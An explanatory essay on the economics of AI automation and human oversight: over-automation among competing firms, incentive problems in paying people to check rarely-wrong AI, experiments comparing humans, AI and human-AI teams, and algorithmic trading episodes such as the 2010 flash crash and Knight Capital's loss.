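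Profit taxes fail for a related reason. A firm that keeps 60% of its profit still maximizes that profit by automating at the same rate. Giving workers shares in their own employer helps a little, because they spend some of the profits in the sector, but other firms still bear most of the lost sales. No firm would offer such shares voluntarily, because each dollar it gave up would bring back only a few cents in sales.

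The automation tax works by charging each firm for the part of the cost it does not already bear. Each firm bears one seventh of the 0.35, so the tax is the other six sevenths, or 0.30. This reduces the firm's net saving on each task it automates, so it chooses to stop at 35%.

The tax alone would leave each firm worse off than with no tax and no restraint, because it would pay a total of 0.105 per task and gain only 0.061 from automating. Firms come out ahead only if the government refunds the money as a lump sum that doesn't depend on how much they automate, and then the laid-off workers get nothing. If the government instead pays the revenue to those workers, *ℓ* shrinks and so does the tax needed. In the example, the tax settles at 0.21, with 51% of lost pay replaced and 45.5% of tasks automated. Workers' total income is then 78% of its old level instead of 55%, and each firm gains 0.008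 instead of 0.016. This looks like a good bargain, but firms would still have a reason to lobby against it.

A tax authority would also need to know which tasks AI does. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll and purchasing records would allow a rough measure, and that a rough tax would still bring much of the benefit. They warn that a country that imposed the tax alone could drive the work abroad.

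### Where the lost spending might go

The strongest reason to doubt the model is that when a firm stops paying a cashier, its owners have more to spend. The basic version assumes that they spend none of this extra money in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas defend this assumption by arguing that rich people already have the groceries and phones they want, so they spend extra income on luxuries or save it, and that a supermarket can't quickly switch to building yachts.

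They also relax the assumption. If owners spent half of their profits in the sector, as workers do with their wages, the gap in the example would shrink only from 30 points to 26. The gap stays that large partly because the other half of everyone's money leaves the sector, and the model has no other industries whose workers and owners might spend it in this one. The authors expect a model with many industries to give a worse result, because layoffs elsewhere would also reduce sales here, but they have not yet published one, so this remains a guess.

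Savings raise a harder problem, because when owners save more, interest rates should fall until someone borrows the money and spends it, on a factory or a house for instance. Total spending then stays the same, and the standard case for a corrective tax disappears. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this, and say the harm is real only if something blocks the adjustment. Interest rates may already be too close to zero to fall further, or laid-off workers may be unable to borrow against future wages. Near-zero rates come and go with the state of the economy, but most people who lose a job can't borrow this way.

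In the basic model, every task yields the same output whether a person or an AI system does it, so automation never reduces the supply of goods. Lost demand lowers prices instead, and anyone who still has money can buy more with it. The authors' calculation of total profits and wages leaves out that gain. They concede this for a version of the model in which AI produces more per task than a person. The gap widens in that version, because each firm automates further in the hope of taking market share from its rivals, and none succeeds when all do it. But goods also become cheaper, so people as a whole might still be better off.

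How much laid-off workers earn afterwards matters more than these other factors, because it can reverse the result. If they recover all their lost pay, *ℓ* is zero and competing firms automate as much as they would jointly choose. If they find better-paid jobs, *ℓ* is negative and firms automate too little. When the new jobs pay 20% more than the old ones, for example, seven firms would automate 71% of their tasks although 80% would be best for all of them, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. The paper treats this as unlikely, citing Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), who found that displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. But that study covers workers who lost their jobs, and demand for a sector's goods also depends on people who take up new occupations later, so the historical record is less one-sided than the study suggests.

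Falling wages could also slow automation, because firms save less by replacing lower-paid workers. If the wage in the example fell from 1 to 0.5, the gap would halve, but the workers who kept their jobs would earn half as much.

Finally, the gap can vanish if AI becomes very good. As integration friction (*k*) falls from 1, the gap first grows, to 46 points when *k* is 0.65. When *k* reaches 0.35, the seven firms would automate every task whether they decided jointly or separately, so by the owners' standard there is no over-automation left to correct. Workers' total income at full automation is 30% of what it was. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat this as a problem of distribution. The automation tax no longer serves a purpose, so they recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits instead. A government that follows their advice would therefore need to know whether its economy has reached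 the point where firms would jointly choose full automation.

### A similar result that needs no rivals

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi reached a similar conclusion through a different mechanism in *Inefficient Automation* (2025). In their model, workers who lose their jobs to machines eventually move to other work, but they can't borrow enough to get through the change comfortably. Firms ignore that hardship when they decide how much to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a monopolist would make the same mistake, whereas the externality in their own model disappears under monopoly.

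The two models also differ in whom slowing automation is meant to help. Beraja and Zorzi's planner slows it to protect workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's planner would slow it even if workers' welfare had no weight, because over-automation lowers the firms' own profits. In practice the theories may be closer than that. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas place their sector inside a whole economy, one of their two conditions for real harm is that laid-off workers can't borrow, which Beraja and Zorzi assume from the start. Cheap loans or good unemployment insurance would therefore ease both problems, while an agreement among rival firms would help only with the problem caused by their competition.

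Both models concern who does the work and who has money to spend afterwards, not who has control. *The AI Layoff Trap* shows that competition can push firms to automate more than they would jointly choose, even with rational managers and no misaligned AI. To know whether people keep making the decisions, we need to look at the cost of human checks.

### Paying someone to check a system that is rarely wrong

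Suppose Lender B's AI system recommends a decision on every loan application, and a loan officer reviews each recommendation before the decision goes out. She can read the file carefully or approve the recommendation after a glance. The lender can't see which she does. It only learns later whether the final decision was right, and it pays her a bonus for each one that was.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon analysed this situation in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). Let *p* be the share of files on which the AI is wrong, *R* the officer's bonus per correct file, and *g* the effort it takes her to read a file carefully. If she only glances at the file, the answer is right whenever the AI was right, so she earns (1 − *p*)*R* on average. If she reads carefully and catches every error, she earns *R*, minus the effort *g*. Careful reading earns her an extra *pR*, so she does it only if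 *pR* is at least *g*. The bonus must therefore be at least *g*/*p*, which grows without limit as the AI improves.

Take an effort cost of $2 per file and an average loss of $10,000 for each error that slips through:

| Share of files the AI gets wrong | Bonus needed per file | Loss a careful reading prevents per file |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $200 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $10 |

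At a 1% error rate, a careful reading would take the officer $2 worth of effort and save the lender $100, but the lender would have to pay her a $200 bonus to make sure she did it, so it won't. In this example, the bonus is worth paying only if the error rate is above about 1.4%, while a careful reading is worth the effort at any rate above 0.02%. Between those rates, the lender goes without a check that is worth more than the effort it takes.

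The same logic holds when effort varies by degrees. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a theorem about any bonus that rises in proportion to accuracy. They also considered cleverer schemes, such as a prize for an almost perfect month or random spot checks, and found the same problem. If pay depends only on how many final answers are right, the cost of maintaining a given level of effort grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p* for a worker who doesn't mind risk. That is much slower growth than in the table, so the cleverer schemes might delay the problem for a firm.

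The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that pay can't be negative. If the lender could fine the officer $200 for each missed error, it could pay her a few dollars per file and still get careful work, provided careful people never missed anything. But real reviewers do miss things, and few would take a job in which one oversight costs a day's pay. The second is that the lender rewards right answers rather than caught errors. If the AI is wrong in 1% of files, a $200 bounty for each real error she catches would cost only $2 per file on average. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the bounty would have to be $2,000, paid once in a thousand files. The lender would also need to establish who was right every time she overruled the system.

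The model also leaves out conscience and professional pride, though many people do careful work on a flat salary. Wharton, the business school where Bastani and Cachon work, advises managers that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Experiments on human checkers can test that prediction better than a mathematical model can.

### What firms can do instead of paying more

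Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the AI's output. For example, the lender could change the AI's answer on 5% of files and pay the officer $40 for each planted error she corrects. She can't tell these files from the others without reading them, so careful reading earns her an extra $2 per file on average, however reliable the AI has become. An auditor could use the same test, without the payment, to find out whether oversight is nominal.

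The planted errors have to look like the system's real mistakes, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing old mistakes that people have already corrected. Someone also has to make sure that a planted refusal never reaches an applicant. In calculations, the method cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 80% with survey data and roughly 70% with protein data. Those calculations assumed that workers behave as they do in the theory, so the savings still need to be tested in a trial with real people.

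A firm may also respond by deliberately using worse AI. According to Wharton, Bastani and Cachon find that a rational manager might delay better AI, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. Some years earlier, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) reached a related result in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, which models an organisation that wants a person to put effort into learning about the options before a decision. If she expects the AI to decide anyway, she has little reason to make that effort, so the organisation may give her the final say and invest less in the AI's reliability. Here the firm keeps people in charge out of self-interest, and only while it wants their effort. A lender under pressure from a faster rival may not be able to hold its AI back for long.

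The third response is to drop the check and accept the occasional failure, though firms needn't do this for every decision. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI presented a confident prediction. The best arrangement in their study let AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Cachon similarly suggests in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that people should learn to judge when to let the AI take a task and when to step in. He also recommends making inspection quicker. If a better screen layout halved the cost of the officer's effort to $1, the bonus would halve too, and the lender could keep paying it at error rates as low as 1%, instead of 1.4%.

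Splitting the cases this way uses people's attention well, but it also moves decisions from people to the AI. If the AI is confident about 90% of applications, no person reviews them, and the unreviewed share grows as the system improves. No one will notice when the AI is confident and wrong unless the firm separately checks a sample of these applications.

A lender can also redesign the loan officer's job so that less depends on her judgement. She might spend her day confirming identity documents and phoning applicants, tasks that a manager can see and count, while the AI's decision on the loan is final. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model can't represent this change, because nobody is laid off.

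When human attention is expensive, the people who supply it can benefit. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, study investment projects in which people and AI do different tasks. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker slacks off, so the firm has to pay her more to make effort worthwhile. Both her pay and the demand for workers like her can rise. This effect is the opposite of the loss of income in the seven-firm model, and which one is larger may depend on whether the firm still needs the person's effort enough to pay for it.

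### When workers choose not to check

In Bastani and Cachon's model, checking declines because errors become rare. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that it can decline even when the AI is worse than the person. In their model, a worker decides whether to do a task herself or delegate it to the AI and, if she delegates, how carefully to verify the result. She bears the effort, but her employer has more at stake in the outcome.

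In the paper's example, the AI succeeds on 65% of tasks and the worker on 75%. A success is worth 14 more than a failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution. Suppose doing the task herself costs her 2 in effort, and she is so poor at spotting the AI's mistakes that verifying isn't worth her while. Doing the task herself raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, which is worth only 1.4 to her, so she hands everything to the AI, checks nothing, and is 0.6 better off. The institution loses 2.6 from the extra failures and saves only 0.6, because in the example it bears 30% of the cost of her effort, so it is 2 worse off.

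A colleague might be just as fast and accurate but much better at finding errors in someone else's work. If that skill is set high enough in the same formulas, she also delegates, but she then verifies carefully and catches about 59% of the AI's mistakes. Her success rate rises to 80%, and she becomes more valuable to the institution than she was before AI. Although the two workers were equally good at the job by hand, they now differ in value because of a skill that nobody previously had a reason to measure.

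The change can also be sudden. For a given level of verification, the worker's benefit changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates, so she does best by delegating none or all of them. In the example, the worker who is poor at spotting mistakes does every task by hand if the effort is set at 1.39 and delegates every task if it is set at 1.41. A manager who expects carelessness to increase gradually might therefore get no warning. The jump is this sharp partly because the model assumes that all tasks are alike. Real workloads mix easy and hard files, and an officer would probably stop reading the easy ones first.

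Huang and colleagues model a fully rational worker who knows how good the AI is, but real workers often don't know this. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who misjudge the AI's capability, and finds that their misjudgement partly determines whether a better system improves the joint result at all. An officer who thinks the AI is wrong once in a thousand files, when it is wrong once in fifty, will stop reading far too early.

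None of these models of checking depends on competition. The loan officer's attention lapses because it is hard for the lender to observe, and this would happen even if the lender were a monopolist. Competition makes the problem worse because a lender that pays $200 a file for careful review has to charge borrowers for it, while a rival that doesn't buy careful review has no such cost to pass on. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention Bastani and Cachon's result for this reason, as the weakening of a check on automation, but they don't include it in their own equations.

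Even if planted errors keep the cost of an attentive check at about $2 a file, a profit-seeking lender will stop checking once the AI's mistakes are rare enough. If a bad loan costs the lender $10,000, checking approvals is profitable until the AI makes fewer than one such mistake in 5,000 files. A wrong refusal costs the lender much less, perhaps the $1,000 it would have earned from a good borrower. The lender doesn't count the applicant's own loss, so it stops checking refusals once the AI makes fewer than one such mistake in 500 files.

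## Experiments comparing people, AI, and people who check AI

Real loan officers overturn some of the AI's correct decisions, but the calculations for Lender B assumed that an officer who reads a file carefully catches the AI's mistakes and adds none of her own. If she overturns enough correct decisions, her review lowers accuracy, and the lender gains by dropping it even if she works for free. Researchers have measured the effect of a checker by comparing people alone, AI alone, and people who see the AI's answer before they decide.

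### What 106 experiments found before mid-2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

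Hedges' *g* expresses each of these gaps as the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), so that experiments with different scales can be compared. People with AI scored lower than the better of person and AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but higher than people alone (*g* = +0.64). If a test had a standard deviation of 10 points and the better of the two averaged 80, people with AI would average 77.7 and people alone 71.3. On average, a firm that cared only about the score would have done better to let whichever was better, the person or the AI, work alone.

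The average combines opposite results from different tasks. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers got both results using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help. People who classified pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to ignore the AI.

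The effect also differed by type of task, with *g* at −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does, and +0.19 when they wrote or designed something. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the 34 comparisons involving creative work were too few to show that the gain was real. The results may have differed because a writer can supply the idea and leave the routine text to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each did the whole job and the person then picked an answer. The researchers divided the task in advance in only three of the experiments.

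*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that these experiments gave people too little chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants whether their answers were right, and the typical study had 30 tasks in a single session with no practice. When people got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's answer, the combination tended to do better than either people or the AI alone (*g* = 0.3, though the interval includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, it did worse on average than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). None of the studies varied feedback on purpose, so something else may explain the difference. If feedback does matter, a loan officer would have trouble learning, because she finds out months later that a borrower has defaulted and never finds out whether an applicant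 she refused would have repaid.

The figure of −0.23 is now mostly of historical interest because it depends on how often the AI outperformed the person. Human experts score about 65% on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, GPT-4 scored 39% in late 2023 and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. The separate results for tasks where the person was stronger and tasks where the AI was stronger matter more today. If they still hold, each improvement in AI moves some tasks from the first group, where a human checker raised accuracy, to the second, where the checker lowered it. But language models can also cite evidence and explain their answers in words, which might make their mistakes easier to catch.

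### Checking language models

Four studies from 2026 bear on this:

- Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, held a quiz tournament for 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, and then gave its final answer.
- Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had 66 law students check debt-collection files from a Los Angeles court against seven legal requirements. Some had an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages, and the others worked alone.
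- Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 members of the public. They then tested rules for choosing between the two answers according to how confident each side was.
- Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, reanalysed ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing the response of an AI model.

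| Task | People alone | AI alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz (Gor and colleagues) | 43% | 59% (one AI picked at random) | 82% |
| Court files (Worledge and colleagues) | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Mixed questions (Xu and colleagues) | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Multiple choice with GPT-4o (Kong and colleagues) | 61% | 88% | 85% |
| Multiple choice with Llama-3.1-8b (Kong and colleagues) | 61% | 79% | 80% |

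The court figures are averages over the seven requirements, and the 61% covers the workers of both AI models together.

Only the quiz players clearly beat their AI. They scored above the 78% they would have got by always picking the better of the two AI answers, partly because discussion sometimes led them to a right answer that nobody had given at first. They also improved with practice. When the two AI agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later.

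But the organisers had asked for questions that people and AI would find hard in different ways. People struggled with precise facts and AI with indirect cultural references, so one could often answer what the other couldn't. People and AI may not have such different strengths when they review a lender's files. The agents also ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind newer ones, so in a team today there would probably be fewer questions where one had to make up for the other.

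The court study comes closest to an ordinary office job. A court issues a default judgment for the creditor when the debtor never replies, and in Los Angeles only 6% of people sued over debts reply. Students with the assistant were about five percentage points more accurate and 26% faster than students without it. They were only about one point more accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

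Students with the assistant spent about 37 seconds on each requirement, or a little over four minutes on a file. A difference of one percentage point across seven requirements is 0.07 mistakes per file, so by a rough calculation a reviewer would correct about one mistake an hour, after subtracting any she introduced. An hour is a short time to spend preventing a mistake that would have let a creditor take someone's wages without proper evidence, but a long time to spend finding a missing address that the creditor can easily supply.

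The human review that courts do now is a low standard for AI to beat. Worledge and colleagues checked 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment and found six with defects that should have led to rejection, but the court had rejected none of them. Its staff have about four minutes per file and no AI assistant. Unassisted students, who had up to ten minutes and a checklist, caught 73% of these defects, and students with the assistant caught 82%. The test had only 11 files with such defects, so the nine-point gain is a difference of one file.

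Xu and colleagues found much less to gain from human judgement. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of their questions, so even perfect choices between the two answers would have scored about 78%. The rules they tested reached only 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the AI alone, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. The study was also far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

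In the experiment, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for the questions on which it was least confident. This raised their accuracy from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's own. They improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, an increase that could be due to chance. The help therefore mostly let people copy right answers and did less for a checker's task of catching wrong ones. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have done better. On one set of questions about deception, even untrained people slightly outscored the AI. They were better at noticing manipulation, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats.

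### Why a checker may help, hurt or add nothing

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory to explain these mixed results. Suppose the loan officer reads a payslip that shows a recent raise, and the AI then recommends approval. If the AI based its recommendation on the same payslip and she treats it as an independent opinion, she counts the raise twice. According to the theory, the results depend on how accurate the AI is and on *overlap*, the share of the AI's evidence that she already has.

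Kong and colleagues, who are the same six researchers, give formulas for yes-or-no decisions. Take an officer who is right on 76% of files by herself, gives the AI's evidence full weight and ignores any overlap. The formulas then divide the possible AI systems into three regions:

| Overlap | AI makes her less accurate | Officer with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | never | AI accuracy below 82% | AI accuracy above 82% |
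| 90% | AI accuracy below 74% | AI accuracy from 74% to 77% | AI accuracy above 77% |

In this example, even the worst possible AI system in the first region does little harm, lowering the officer's accuracy from 76% to 75% at 90% overlap. The third region matters more for competition, because a lender whose AI has reached that region makes more accurate decisions without the officer.

A perfectly rational officer would discount the shared evidence and would then never do worse than the AI alone. In this theory, the AI alone does better only because people combine evidence badly. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes more accurate if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

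The ChatBench data support the three regions better than they support double-counting as the cause. GPT-4o fell in the region where AI alone does best, and the weaker Llama model fell on its border. But estimated overlap was low, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the workers' main mistake was giving the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they adopted its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that adopted it 92% of the time raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. With Llama, a similar rule scored 1.4 points lower than the workers, probably because the workers could read Llama's reasoning and notice when it made no sense.

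This undertrust is the opposite of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation without checking it. The World Economic Forum article describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts or missed problems that the system hadn't flagged. They made errors about 55% of the time even when the information they needed was in front of them. In the court study, law students caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted a few that students without the AI would have caught.

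The same person can trust an AI too much and too little. Gor and colleagues found that when one of two AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The teams trusted the wrong AI because it agreed with them. Telling staff to trust AI more, or to trust it less, won't fix this. Quotations from the file may help more, because an officer can check a quoted payslip faster than she can reconsider the whole application.

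### Hiring decisions in real firms

Laboratory tasks last an hour or two, and little depends on the answers. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) instead studied hiring at 15 firms that employed people for routine service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. Half of the workers left within 99 days. To find people who would stay, the firms adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, using an algorithm based on how earlier workers had done. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

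The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, which let the researchers compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Hoffman and colleagues then compared 445 managers by how often they passed over a higher-rated applicant for a lower-rated one. The more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their hires left, even at the same site. The available figures on output per hour showed no benefit from overruling the test, so these managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers.

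Managers who had the hiring test did better than managers without it, and the more they departed from its advice, the worse they did, which matches the laboratory pattern. But the researchers had no record of job offers, so a manager would appear to have overruled the test if her green-rated applicants had all turned her down. The researchers also didn't assign managers at random. Even if overruling the test often is a mistake, managers who do it rarely may have good reasons.

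Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a different division of labour. A recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters reviewed the interview and made the hiring decision.

The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, although recruiters had expected them to do worse. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) also quotes results showing that 18% more applicants started work and 17% more were still there after 30 days. About 4% more people per offer were still in the job a month later, so the additional offers apparently didn't go to weaker applicants. The review article *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one type of job.

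The experiment shows that AI can gather better information for a human decision. It doesn't show whether people should keep making that decision, because the AI didn't choose whom to hire in any group. Firms already have a reason to try letting it choose. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one. If a firm automated its interviews to save money, human review would become a larger part of its remaining costs.

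### What accuracy scores leave out

Accuracy scores don't measure who is accountable for a mistake. If a loan officer refuses an applicant, the applicant can ask her for reasons and complain to her manager, and the officer's career can suffer if she was wrong. Nobody can discipline an AI system, although a court can still hold the lender liable. This is a reason to keep a person in charge even if she is slightly less accurate, but only if she has real influence over the decision. An officer with 72 seconds per file may mainly serve to take the blame for decisions she had no time to change.

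Rare disasters hardly affect an accuracy score. Kong and colleagues' analysis covers 2,199 answers, but a researcher would need about 30,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure that happens once in 10,000. Accuracy scores also count every mistake equally, while a fraud ring that learns what Lender B's system approves could cost more than years of ordinary bad loans. Suppose an officer makes the lender's decisions one percentage point less accurate, and each mistake costs $10,000. Over 10,000 files, that adds 100 mistakes and costs the lender $1 million, but she is still worth having if she stops one fraud that would have cost $2 million. She might not stop it, though. The pilots in the flight simulators often didn't catch the failures that the automated system missed, even though that was their job.

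Experiments also need correct answers to score decisions against, and for some decisions people disagree about what is correct. Hoffman and colleagues counted a hire as good if the worker stayed, but a manager might instead want to give a chance to someone with a patchy work history. In Los Angeles, several judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay (evidence about what someone said outside court), which would make debt cases harder to prove and slower to review. An accuracy test can't settle whether the added protection for debtors is worth the delay. Worledge and colleagues worry that software built around today's rules could make such changes harder, because someone would have to rebuild it every time a judge changed how she read the rules.

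Most of these experiments tested people who had learned the task without AI. The World Economic Forum article argues that checkers lose their skill once AI does the work they used to practise on. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI may stop noticing what a contract leaves out. The article doesn't measure this loss, and experiments that last a few hours can't. But if the argument is right, the existing results overstate how much future checkers will add, especially those who never did the job by hand.

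The article's remedy is regular practice without the AI, just as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. A lender could have its loan officers decide one application in twenty without the AI, then compare their decisions with the AI's. Some of those applicants would wait days for an answer that a rival gives in seconds. A rival that skipped the practice would save money immediately, and when it needed a skilled officer, it could try to hire one the first lender had trained.

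## Share trading and retail pricing, where software already decides

Most of the experiments on human checkers lasted a few hours, but share trading provides more than twenty years of evidence. Until the early 2000s, people handled most trades in shares, futures and currencies. Software now handles nearly all of them, and it also sets prices for many petrol stations, hotels and rented flats. Most of these programs are far simpler than current AI systems, but firms let them make decisions that involve real money.

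### Why a few microseconds are worth paying for

A *market maker* is a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell a share, and earns the gap between its two prices, the *spread*. Suppose one offers to sell a share at £100.01. The price of a closely related investment then jumps in another market, and every fast firm can see that the share is now worth £100.10. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, while five rivals send messages to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time. If a rival's message comes first, the rival gains 9 pence a share and the market maker loses the same amount. If all six firms are equally fast, the market maker avoids this loss only one time in six.

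Economists call this *latency arbitrage*. The winner and the losers have the same information, so a tiny lead in speed is worth a lot of money. In *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (2023), Budish describes a company that spent $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip for a message between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster links soon made the cable obsolete.

Budish, Cramton and Shim studied one of these races in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They compared a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index with a fund that tracks the same index. The two prices move together over an hour but diverge for milliseconds at a time, and a fast firm can then buy the cheaper one and sell the other. Competition forced firms to act faster, as the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the typical profit on each contract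 hardly changed.

The firms are in much the same position as the two lenders. If they all slowed down equally, they would share the same prize and save the cost of the equipment, but a firm that slowed down alone would lose every race. In the paper's model, firms spend on speed until their total spending equals the prize. Market makers widen their spreads to cover what they lose to faster rivals, so ordinary investors ultimately pay for all the spending on speed.

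For years nobody could measure the total cost of races between high-speed traders, because public trading records leave out the losers' messages. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message, including failed ones, that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange on the shares of about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. A typical share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, about one a minute, which made up 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long.

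The average race was worth only about £2. Together, the races cost investors about 50 pence for every £10,000 they traded, which was about 17% of what they paid in spreads. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at $5 billion a year across the world's share markets. Six firms won 82% of the races.

So competition does shut people out of these decisions. But Aquilina and colleagues note that electronic trading as a whole clearly made trading cheaper, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The later race for microseconds reversed only part of that gain, so an investor who pays 50 pence to fast traders may still pay less than she would have paid a human dealer in 1990.

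### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling that day because investors feared that Greece would default. Standing orders to buy the E-mini, the most traded future on the S&P 500, had also shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 pm, according to the official staff report's summary, reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

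At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. It used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, rather than hiring a broker or having its staff enter the orders by hand. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of this size, for which the company had combined manual orders with programs that took price into account, had taken more than five hours.

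High-frequency traders, firms whose software trades large volumes very quickly, probably bought the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so at 2:41 they began to sell. Their trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster, although few long-term buyers had arrived. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but their total holdings grew by only about 200. By then the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes.

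At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, and an auction then set a new price. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

Individual shares were still falling. Many firms had set their trading programs to pause after a sharp price move so that people could assess the situation. Staff had to work out whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms withdrew from the market. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could handle only some of the shares they usually traded. With so few buyers left, some trades went through at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, as low as one cent or as high as $100,000. By 3:00 most prices were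 back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades.

The crash did not require any program to malfunction. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that high-frequency traders responded to prices during the crash much as they had on the three days before. The fund's program wasn't the whole cause, since it made less than half of long-term sellers' sales between 2:32 and 2:45. American authorities also prosecuted Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to *spoofing*, which means placing orders intending to cancel them.

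People at the fund had chosen the program's instructions. They may have been able to step in, but the program kept selling until about 2:51, well after the price had started to recover.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. It had updated its order-routing software to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, describes what went wrong.

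A technician copied the new code to seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted how many shares the function had bought or sold, and had never retested the function. The new software reused the on-off setting that had once activated the old function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server with the setting on, the old function started and kept sending orders to the market, because it could no longer detect when a customer's order had been filled.

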